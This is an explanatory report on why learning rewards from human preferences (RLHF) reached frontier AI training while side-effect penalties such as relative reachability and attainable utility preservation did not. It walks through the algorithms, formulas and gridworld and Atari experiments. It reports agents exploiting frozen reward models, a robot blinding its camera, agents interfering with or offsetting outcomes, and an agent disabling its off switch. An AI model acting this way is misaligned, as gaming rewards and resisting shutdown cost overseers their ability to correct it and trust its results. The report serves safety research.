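# Why learning rewards from human preferences reached frontier AI training and side-effect penalties did not

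## The problem both methods addressed: rewards that leave things out

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. Between about 2017 and 2020, researchers tried two ways of coping with a rule that is wrong or incomplete. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare pieces of the program's behaviour, and a second program infers a reward from their choices. A side-effect penalty keeps the written reward but subtracts from it when the program disturbs its surroundings. The preference method, applied to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now a standard part of their training. There is no public evidence that a formal side-effect penalty is used to train the leading commercial models.

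Both methods are described in the same terms. The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on, such as a video game or a simulated robot and the floor under it. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the full condition of everything in it, and the agent chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward* for that step. Often the agent sees only part of the state, such as the picture on a screen, which researchers call an *observation*. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a run, or *episode*. Later rewards usually count for slightly less than earlier ones, so the quantity to maximise is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is a little below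 1.

The reward is the only thing in this arrangement that connects the agent to the designer's wishes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler version, in which an agent must get from A to B as quickly as possible and the vase stands on the shortest path. Suppose the agent loses one point per step and going around the vase takes two extra steps. The path through the vase then scores two points higher, no matter how valuable the vase is. Because the reward has no term for vases, the agent will break one for any gain in reward, however small.

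The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but that would protect only the vase. Amodei and colleagues observe that the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that nobody can list every such harm beforehand. The designer wanted something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense". Krakovna and colleagues connect this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in logic-based AI, where a programmer who describes an action must also specify everything that the action leaves unchanged. The reward designer would similarly have to specify everything that *ought* to stay unchanged.

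The designer also cannot simply forbid irreversible changes, because some tasks involve them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which cannot be done without breaking eggs, whereas an agent can reach B without breaking the vase. A side effect is therefore a change to the environment that the task does not require and that the designer would not want.

More training does not fix a reward that leaves something out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates this kind of problem from robustness problems, such as an agent falling into lava when the layout of a level changes. Falling into lava lowers the agent's reward, so training it to collect more reward also discourages falling in. But there is no penalty for breaking the vase, so a more capable agent will only find the shortest path more reliably.

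### Two responses

One response is to learn the missing preferences from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write a reward for these tasks in terms of a robot's sensor readings, but most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg. So people watch pairs of short clips and choose the better one, and a neural network, the reward model, learns to give scores that agree with their choices. The agent then trains on those scores. If the vase appears in the clips and the people watching notice it and care about it, their choices will carry that information, and no designer has to think of vases in advance. Leike and colleagues remark that a learned reward that matched the designer's real wishes would make the specification problem disappear, but they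 add that the agent would need to generalise from people's feedback to situations where they had given none.

The other response is to penalise disturbance in general. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. First, people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random change to it is more likely to be bad than good. Second, side effects are much more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture, so one penalty might serve for both. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the two points that an agent gains by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette. Defining "change" is hard. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan might count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the programmer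 describes the state. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), the formulas that matter most for what follows, measure what the agent could still reach or achieve instead of comparing appearances.

In 2018 it was not at all clear which approach would be more useful against side effects. Krakovna and colleagues discussed learning from human feedback as an alternative to their own method, a built-in penalty. They doubted that feedback would teach an agent to be cautious in general, because much would depend on how varied the situations were in which people corrected it. They expected the penalty to be more robust, but also thought the two methods could work together, with the penalty reducing the amount of human input needed.

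### Where the two lines came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out a research agenda rather than results. It named five problems: avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. Reward hacking is when an agent exploits a loophole in its reward, like a cleaning robot that switches off its camera so that it sees no dirt. Google Research's summary of the paper, *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

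The agenda puts the two responses under different headings. The penalty on disturbance belongs to the first problem, where the designer has written down the wrong objective. Learned rewards come up chiefly under scalable oversight, where the designer has a way to judge the agent but can't use it often. One example is a cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. No one can do that after every training run, so Amodei and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the user's judgement from a small number of cases. They add that an effective method of this sort would probably be useful for reinforcement learning apart from safety.

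They also proposed experiments, and the two plans differ in scale. For side effects, they suggested a toy environment with a simple goal and many vases, randomly rearranged each episode, to see whether an agent could learn to avoid them without being told to. After that, "the next step might be to move to real environments", with nothing specific in between. For oversight, they suggested starting with a very simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in only a tenth of the episodes. Atari games would come next, and then something like robot locomotion, with people supplying the rewards if the method needed few enough of them. The later experiments followed these plans fairly closely.

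### The test beds

A gridworld is a simulated board of squares on which an agent moves. Leike and colleagues built a suite of them, none larger than ten squares by ten, each meant to isolate one safety problem. The agent can go left, right, up or down. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and in a typical world the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 50 for reaching the goal square. Each world also has a performance function, a score that represents what the designer really wants and that the agent never sees.

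In the world for side effects, a box takes the place of the vase. It blocks the direct route to the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it, as in the puzzle game Sokoban, so that a box in a corner stays there. The performance function equals the reward minus 10 points for a box in a corner, or minus 5 for a box against a wall. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, gives the totals:

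| Route | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, pushing the box into a corner | 45 | 35 |
| Detour, pushing the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

The agent's only incentive to do damage is the two extra points it gets by scoring 45 instead of 43. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect high reward regardless of whether the box could be moved back. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm has a mechanism for dealing with the problem.

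Atari games are a much larger test. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced software that lets a learning program play hundreds of games written for the Atari 2600, a home console. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), the games suit research because they are varied, challenging for people, and free of experimenter's bias, having been developed by an independent party. MuJoCo, the remaining test bed, is a physics simulator in which an agent controls the joints of a robot body and learns movements such as running or hopping.

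In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested their method on seven Atari games and eight MuJoCo tasks. Other researchers had run smaller experiments with learned preferences years before. The 2017 paper cites work from 2012 and 2014 on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, where the reward was a weighted sum of features the researchers had chosen by hand. The MuJoCo tasks have dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari agents had no hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues present scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning as their key contribution. By the time researchers were testing side-effect penalties on gridworlds of a few dozen squares, the preference method had already been scaled up greatly once, and its use in language models was the second large increase.

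Some of the same researchers worked on both methods, so the contrast is not explained by rival camps with different habits. Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind co-wrote the preference paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* and the relative reachability paper, and Jan Leike co-wrote the first two. Leike and colleagues say they left reward learning out of the *AI Safety Gridworlds* suite because it was harder to specify as a gridworld. They chose gridworlds for the other problems because such small environments make learning easy and leave few other factors that could confuse the results. They consider gridworlds a minimal check because an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to behave safely in a more complex environment.

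The test beds also measure different things. In their main Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid the game's score from the agent and used it afterwards to measure the agent's performance. This tests whether human comparisons can stand in for an existing reward, but not whether the agent spares things the score omits, which is all the box world tests. Success on Atari is therefore weak evidence that learned preferences would save the vase. Because the designers of the penalty built the box world for testing it, success there is also weak evidence that it would work in environments they had not built for that purpose.

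### What it means to cross scales

In the rest of this report, a method *crosses scales* when a recognisable version of its algorithm, first shown in a small simulated setting, becomes part of training leading commercial models. "Small" here means small compared with the work of a language model, so it includes Atari games, even though they are large compared with gridworlds. The definition is about algorithms because an idea can spread without its algorithm. For example, a company might train its models to prefer reversible steps without ever computing a penalty. It would then be using the idea behind side-effect penalties, but no version of relative reachability or AUP.

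A problem can recur in new systems whether or not a remedy is carried over with it. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that has to remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. In 2018 this was an illustration, but it is now an ordinary hazard for any AI agent with access to a file system. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds, including the box world, into text and had four language models play them without a description of the goal or the scoring. In the box world, the visible reward exceeded the hidden score by 6.4 to 9.5 points on average. Çağatan and Zhao do not count this as a large divergence. But the original penalty is at most 10 points, so if they kept the original scoring, all four models left the box in a corner or against a wall in well over half of their episodes. The models had no way of knowing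 that the box mattered, and the box world was designed to create that situation.

The question is why the algorithm for learning rewards from comparisons reached frontier AI training when the algorithms for penalising side effects, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, did not. Calling one a success and the other a failure assumes that they were attempts at the same thing. With only one method on each side, almost any difference between them can also look like the cause. Three differences are usually suggested.

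The two methods need different inputs. Learning rewards from human preferences needs only behaviour that people can judge by comparing examples, such as two clips of a robot or two paragraphs of text. A side-effect penalty needs a description of the environment's state and a baseline state to compare it with.

Another explanation is commercial. Training on human preferences gives a company a product its customers like better, so the company has a reason to pay for the work. A side-effect penalty protects against harm that may never affect sales, and it can make the agent slower at its task.

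The last concerns computation. A reward model only has to score what the agent did, but a side-effect penalty generally depends on what would have happened if the agent had done something else. Estimating that takes a world model, either a simulator or a learned predictor of what follows from an action. Relative reachability in its exact form also requires listing the environment's possible states.

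## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Checking any of these explanations requires a close look at the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues train two neural networks at the same time, a policy and a reward model. The reward model takes an observation and an action and outputs a number, r̂(o, a). Both networks start with random weights.

### The training loop

Three processes make up the training:

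1. The policy acts in the environment, the reward model scores every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect higher scores.
2. The system cuts pairs of short trajectory segments out of this behaviour and shows them to a person as clips. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the answers, so that its scores agree better with what people chose.

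The policy keeps practising while people label clips of what it did a little earlier and the reward model trains on their labels. Each update to the reward model changes the rewards the policy is trained to earn. Some learning algorithms work poorly when the rewards change during training, so Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. They used A2C for the Atari games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the simulated robots. They changed the standard settings very little, because once the reward model has supplied its scores, the rest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

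An untrained reward model can permanently send the policy in a bad direction, so the reward model was trained on an initial set of comparisons before the policy began to learn. In the Atari runs, this set was the first 500 comparisons, which showed a policy acting at random. In the robot runs, a quarter of all comparisons came from this opening stage. Requests for labels then became less frequent as training went on.

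### From choices to scores

People supply choices, but the policy needs numbers. Christiano and colleagues connect the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Add up the reward model's scores over each clip, and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

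where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal totals give 50%. Totals of 2.0 and 1.0 give 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Totals of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%, since only the difference counts. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

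loss = −Σ (μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂)

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs and P₂ is 1 − P₁. The two μ values record the answer: 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and ½ each for a tie. Pairs marked "can't tell" drop out. With totals of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if the person chose the second. The less expected answer pushes harder on the network, raising the scores for what happened in the second clip and lowering them for what happened in the first.

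Each human judgment compares whole clips, which are 25 steps long in the Atari games, and doesn't indicate which steps mattered. The network infers this from many comparisons. If people keep preferring clips in which the agent shoots an enemy ship, and the shooting is the only thing those clips share, the network's score for shooting goes up.

The formula needs a correction for human error. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance that a person prefers the clip with the lower total reward shrinks towards zero as the gap between the totals grows. But someone who labels thousands of pairs at a few seconds each will sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) corrects the prediction P to 0.9P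 + 0.05, which turns the 73% above into about 71%. The correction matters more when the gap is large, because it limits the effect of a mistake. If the totals differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss is about 10 under the plain formula and about 3 with the correction.

A single choice also doesn't show how much better the preferred clip is. Ibarz and colleagues note that comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The model can learn the difference only if it happens to see other comparisons that include clips with scores in between. They blame this in part for poor results in Seaquest, a submarine game in which the agent kept shooting enemies and never learned to surface with the divers it had rescued. Similarly, a person can report in one comparison that the clip with the broken vase is worse, but would need many more to convey how much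 worse.

The comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding the same constant to every step raises both totals equally and changes no prediction. Before using the scores to train the policy, Christiano and colleagues shift them to an average of zero and rescale them to a fixed spread, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of its rewards.

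### Choosing which clips to show

Human answers are the scarce resource, so it makes sense to ask people to compare the clips that would improve the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the labels, and averaged their normalised scores to get the reward. To choose questions, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and used each model to predict the human's choice. They then sent people the pairs on which the predictions differed most, because an answer will probably add little when all three models agree.

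The reasoning for choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement is sound, but the benefit was doubtful. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it slowed training and was no better than random choice. They kept the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss and the 10% correction.

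### Results on robots and games

An agent can still learn about its task from other signals when the score is hidden. If an episode ends whenever a robot falls over, for example, the agent can learn something about falling from the ending alone. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings. In the Atari games, they also covered the score display with a black patch, and in the driving game Enduro they covered the speedometer too.

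Contractors did most of the labelling. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. They had to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and judge only what was visible in it. A guide then defined "better". For Hopper, a one-legged robot, raters were to compare movement to the right first and use height to break ties. The contractors were in effect relaying a goal the researchers had already written in English. Raters who follow such a guide may well overlook a broken vase that it does not mention, and a clip of under two seconds may end before any harm is visible.

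For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward and on *synthetic* labels from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward.

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "ant" run. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all of them, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also covered behaviour that usually leads up to success. Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, where they worked clearly better. Contractors on that task had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The eight tasks were not especially demanding tests of reward learning, however,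 because their true rewards were simple functions of things like position and speed. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler method could have learned them.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the results with 5,500 human labels were mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic labels got near that level but took longer. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached it. A typical Breakout score was 20, or 50 with enough labels. Agents trained on human labels usually did as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the agent with human labels failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.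 In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the real score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom sees any reward from the score, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the Atari games. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run, so the small differences between human and synthetic labels may be due to chance. On two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one author did the labelling because time was short. These limitations don't overturn the broad finding that a few thousand comparisons can replace a score in most of these tasks, because it rests on enough separate tasks.

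### Behaviour with no score to copy

Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three behaviors for which nobody had written a reward, since the method would be of little use if it only recovered existing scores. The Hopper robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The Half-Cheetah robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it.

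The backflip became the best-known result. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, presented the work as a step towards safe AI. DeepMind (2017) listed backflips among the things its system could learn from a non-expert, in some cases with as little as 30 minutes of feedback. In the paper, however, the authors themselves gave the feedback for all three new behaviours. These behaviours had no true score to measure against, so the evidence that the agents had learned them is a set of videos, which is good enough for a backflip because anyone can see whether the robot did one.

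### What the labels cost

Watching a whole Atari run of 50 million steps at normal speed would take more than 900 hours. The reward model makes this unnecessary by scoring the steps that nobody watches. In the Atari runs, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover about 0.55% of the agent's experience. (The abstract of the conference version, by Christiano and colleagues, gives a general figure of about 0.1%.) Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, so an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

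Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent cost about $25, for about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor. Labelling 5,000 pairs took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since the computing already cost about as much as the labelling. The true cost of labelling was higher, because the estimate uses the lowest legal wage and leaves out the researchers' own work. But even at several times the price, any research group that could pay for the training could have afforded the labels.

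### Taking the algorithm apart

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time to see which ones mattered. They used synthetic labels, which let them repeat each run.

Clips were much more useful than single frames, which would have required significantly more comparisons to match the same results. People need a moment to understand what they are looking at, and after that a longer clip takes proportionally longer to judge. The researchers tried to pick the shortest clip length at which that initial moment no longer took up most of the judging time. They also tried training the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that predicting exact values is hard. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced every reward to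 roughly its sign, neither comparisons nor true rewards were consistently better.

Collecting all the labels at the start of training, and never updating the reward model afterward, sometimes produced a Pong agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them. It kept up extremely long rallies by repeating the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, as a handwritten reward also can, and the agent pursued that part. An untrained agent mostly misses the ball, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few won ones. Human error can't be the cause, because the labels in this experiment came from the true score.

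Ibarz and colleagues ran a harsher version of this test by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a model that was still learning. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The reward model's scores climbed while the real game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model. When labelling continued during training, people could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common. Temporary drops of this kind also occurred during normal training, especially when labels contained mistakes, but the exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. Running all three processes at once is therefore part of what makes the method work, as well as a way to save time.

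### What earlier methods could do

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) sorts the preference-based work from before 2017 by whether it used people's choices to learn a policy directly, a model of the preferences, or a reward. Two earlier lines of work are closest to the 2017 method.

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) tested its approach on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. *APRIL*, by the same authors (2012), added a way to choose which behaviour to show next. The agent performs a complete run, and an expert states whether it is better than the best run so far. The program describes each run by the share of time the agent spent in various "sensori-motor states", which are clusters of similar sensor and motor readings. It scores the run with a weighted sum of those shares,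 choosing weights that fit the expert's rankings.

Akrour and colleagues tested this on two small problems. In one, an underpowered car has to get up a steep hill; in the other, the agent sets monthly drug doses for a simulated cancer patient described by two numbers, tumour size and toxicity. After about 15 rankings, the method caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration. In these tests, a simple rule ranked the runs in place of a human expert, for example by the sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of treatment.

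Christiano and colleagues' description of the features in *APRIL* as hand-coded is only partly fair. *APRIL* valued a run as a weighted sum, which limits what the reward can express, but the program found the clusters it used as features automatically. Akrour and colleagues stress that this took no knowledge of the task. The method was limited more by the simple form of its reward and the size of the problems than by manual work. It also needed few comparisons from its expert, and a later paper from the same line of work, *Programming by Feedback* (2014), already allowed for users whose judgement was unreliable.

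The idea of comparing short clips came from *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They showed their expert pairs of clips that began in the same state and usually lasted 10 or 20 steps. They assumed that the expert had an ideal policy in mind and preferred whichever clip came closer to it. The learning program kept a probability distribution over what that policy might be and updated it after each answer. The candidate policies were weighted combinations of features given in advance, with 12 to 100 weights. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright, and the expert was again a program.

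| | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge compares | Complete runs | Short clips from the same starting state | Clips of 1–2 seconds, usually from different states |
| Who judges in the tests | A fixed rule | A program with a target policy | Contractors, the authors, or a program |
| What the method learns | A weighted sum over clusters of sensor readings | The weights of a policy over given features | A neural network that scores observations and actions |
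| Hardest tasks | Hill-climbing car, simulated drug dosing | Bicycle balancing | Atari games from screen images |

Using short clips greatly reduced the human time needed per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time.

Wilson and colleagues also needed what they call a "strong simulator", one that could start from a chosen state and run any policy from there. Christiano and colleagues did not. Their clips generally begin in different situations, which makes a choice between them harder to interpret, since one agent may just have started in a better position. They told contractors to ignore how the agent had got there, and the method still worked. At least one early version of the preference method therefore needed a simulator, until other researchers reworked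 the method to remove that need. This complicates the explanation that the method succeeded because it needs no world model. It also suggests that a similar requirement in a 2018 side-effect penalty may be removable, unless the penalty's definition makes it necessary.

Learning rewards from human comparisons scaled to larger problems, but the benefit of query selection, which means choosing the most informative questions to ask, did not reliably carry over. In the hill-climbing car task, Wilson and colleagues found that 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, although the gain was slight in two of their other tasks. On Atari, a related technique brought no reliable gain.

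### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues, who again included people from both DeepMind and OpenAI, tried to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method. People can only compare what the agent happens to do, so if it never reaches an interesting situation, their answers contain little information. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits per hour. Demonstrations help with both problems. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to imitate this play. It then trained on a learned reward, as in the 2017 method, with up to 6,800 labels.

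They tested this on nine games: six of the earlier seven, plus Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore for a long time before finding any reward. Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Adding demonstrations led to progress in both, and across the games the combination typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro the agents played better than people, which imitation alone could not have achieved. But the combination sometimes failed. In Private Eye, preferences made the imitating agent considerably worse unless the researchers also generated extra labels that automatically favoured the expert's clips over the agent's.

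Most of these runs used synthetic labels, and the runs with human labels revealed a problem that was mostly hidden in the 2017 results. Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Part of the problem was wrong key presses. The contractors' error rate was between 5% and 10%, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest came from people trying to be helpful. In Montezuma's Revenge the annotator punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes earned reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. The same tendency to reward promising behaviour had helped in Enduro and Ant. It seems to help when the behaviour people encourage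 really leads to the goal.

Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the learning algorithm for the policy. Instead of a policy-gradient method they used a version of DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action. Their comparison of the two, without demonstrations and with synthetic labels, gives these approximate scores:

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels (2018) | Policy gradient, 5,500 labels (2017) |
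|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The number of labels differs too little between the columns to explain gaps this large. Some of the weak 2017 results, particularly on Breakout and Enduro, seem to have been caused by the algorithm that trained the policy, not by the learned reward. The reward model had nearly the same design in both years. Because it passes only a score to the policy, the researchers could switch to a very different learning algorithm without changing how people gave their preferences.

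## How side-effect penalties work

Like a learned reward, a side-effect penalty reaches the policy as a single number, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can train on it. But no person judges the agent's behaviour. A formula calculates the penalty from the state of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent, at each step, a total reward of

r − β · d(x; b)

where r is the task reward, x is the state the agent has just reached, b is the baseline state and d is the deviation measure. The weight β sets how much task reward the agent loses for a given amount of disturbance.

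A designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. Krakovna and colleagues organised their paper around these two choices because each kind of bad behaviour they described came from making one of them poorly.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the condition of the environment when the agent began. It works if only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to show how it fails when other things change too. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has an unrelated errand, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten, every state that contains the sushi is out of reach, so the environment has moved away from its starting state and the agent is penalised.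 The agent can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the person can eat. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*, meaning that the agent prevents changes it did not cause.

The *inaction* baseline removes this incentive. It is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed an early form in 2017, which compared the outcome with a world where nobody ever switches the AI system on. In a gridworld, the baseline comes from repeating a no-op, an action that does nothing. The person eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

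But using inaction as the baseline causes a different problem. In the Vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the penalty applies at every remaining step of the episode. The agent's best plan is to take the vase off, collect the 50 points and then put it back on the belt to break. This is *offsetting*, where the agent undoes its own work to return to the baseline.

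*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent this, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant when they revised their paper. With this baseline, the penalty compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. Taking the vase off the belt is then penalized once, in the same step that earns the agent its reward. From the next step on, the baseline has the vase safely off the belt, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

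Comparing one step at a time misses delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. An *inaction rollout* addresses this by predicting what would follow from a state if the agent did nothing from then on. The penalty compares a rollout from the present state with one from the baseline state. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues took a weighted average over all later moments so that harm would count however long it was delayed. Both methods require predicting events that may never happen.

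### Measuring the deviation

Krakovna and colleagues base their measures on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the expected value of γᵣᴺ

where N is the number of steps that the best route takes and γᵣ is a discount factor. With γᵣ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γᵣ at 1, distance stops mattering, and in an environment without chance R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

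The first measure, *unreachability*, asks how hard it has become to get to the baseline state:

d = 1 − R(x; b)

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum of 1 whenever an action makes the baseline state permanently unreachable, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues call this *magnitude insensitivity*. It matters most when the task itself requires something irreversible. An agent that has broken an egg for an omelette has already incurred the full penalty, so setting fire to the kitchen would add nothing to it. In the box world, the agent ends up on the other side whichever way it pushes the box and can't restore the original arrangement, so pushing the box into a corner gets the same penalty as pushing it somewhere harmless.

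*Relative reachability* looks at every state instead of one:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. The formula averages, over every state s, how much harder s has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, counting any improvement as zero.

Suppose an environment has four states, all reachable from the baseline, and γᵣ is 1. The agent breaks a vase and can no longer reach the two states in which the vase is whole, so the deviation is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.5. If breaking the vase gains the agent 1 point on its task and it receives the penalty once, the penalty outweighs the gain only when 0.5β is more than 1, so β must exceed 2. A milder accident that cuts off one of the four states has a deviation of 0.25. With β at 3, the penalty is 1.5 for the first accident and 0.75 for the second, so the agent would give up 1 point to avoid the first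 but not the second. If both accidents make the baseline state unreachable, the unreachability measure gives each the maximum deviation of 1, and their penalties are equal whatever the value of β.

β also has an upper limit. If cooking an omelette also makes two of the four states unreachable but earns 10 points, the agent will cook it only if β is below 20.

The third measure is *attainable utility*, which Turner and colleagues use in attainable utility preservation (AUP). It replaces the list of states with a set ℛ of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for some other goal the agent might have been given:

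d = (1/|ℛ|) · Σ |Vᵣ(b) − Vᵣ(x)|

Vᵣ is the most reward the agent could still collect starting from a state if r were its goal. Relative reachability is close to a special case in which there is one goal for each state, which is reaching that state.

The vertical bars mean that the agent is also penalized for becoming *more* able to achieve a goal. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent about to be switched off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch leaves it more able to achieve goals than doing nothing would. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. Either penalty, on decreases alone or on all changes, can be used without changing the rest of the formula, and both also work with relative reachability.

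### Testing the combinations

Krakovna and colleagues tested every pairing of baseline and deviation measure on the three gridworlds. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. They trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged each result over 20 runs with different random seeds. A perfect simulator computed what would happen if the agent did nothing.

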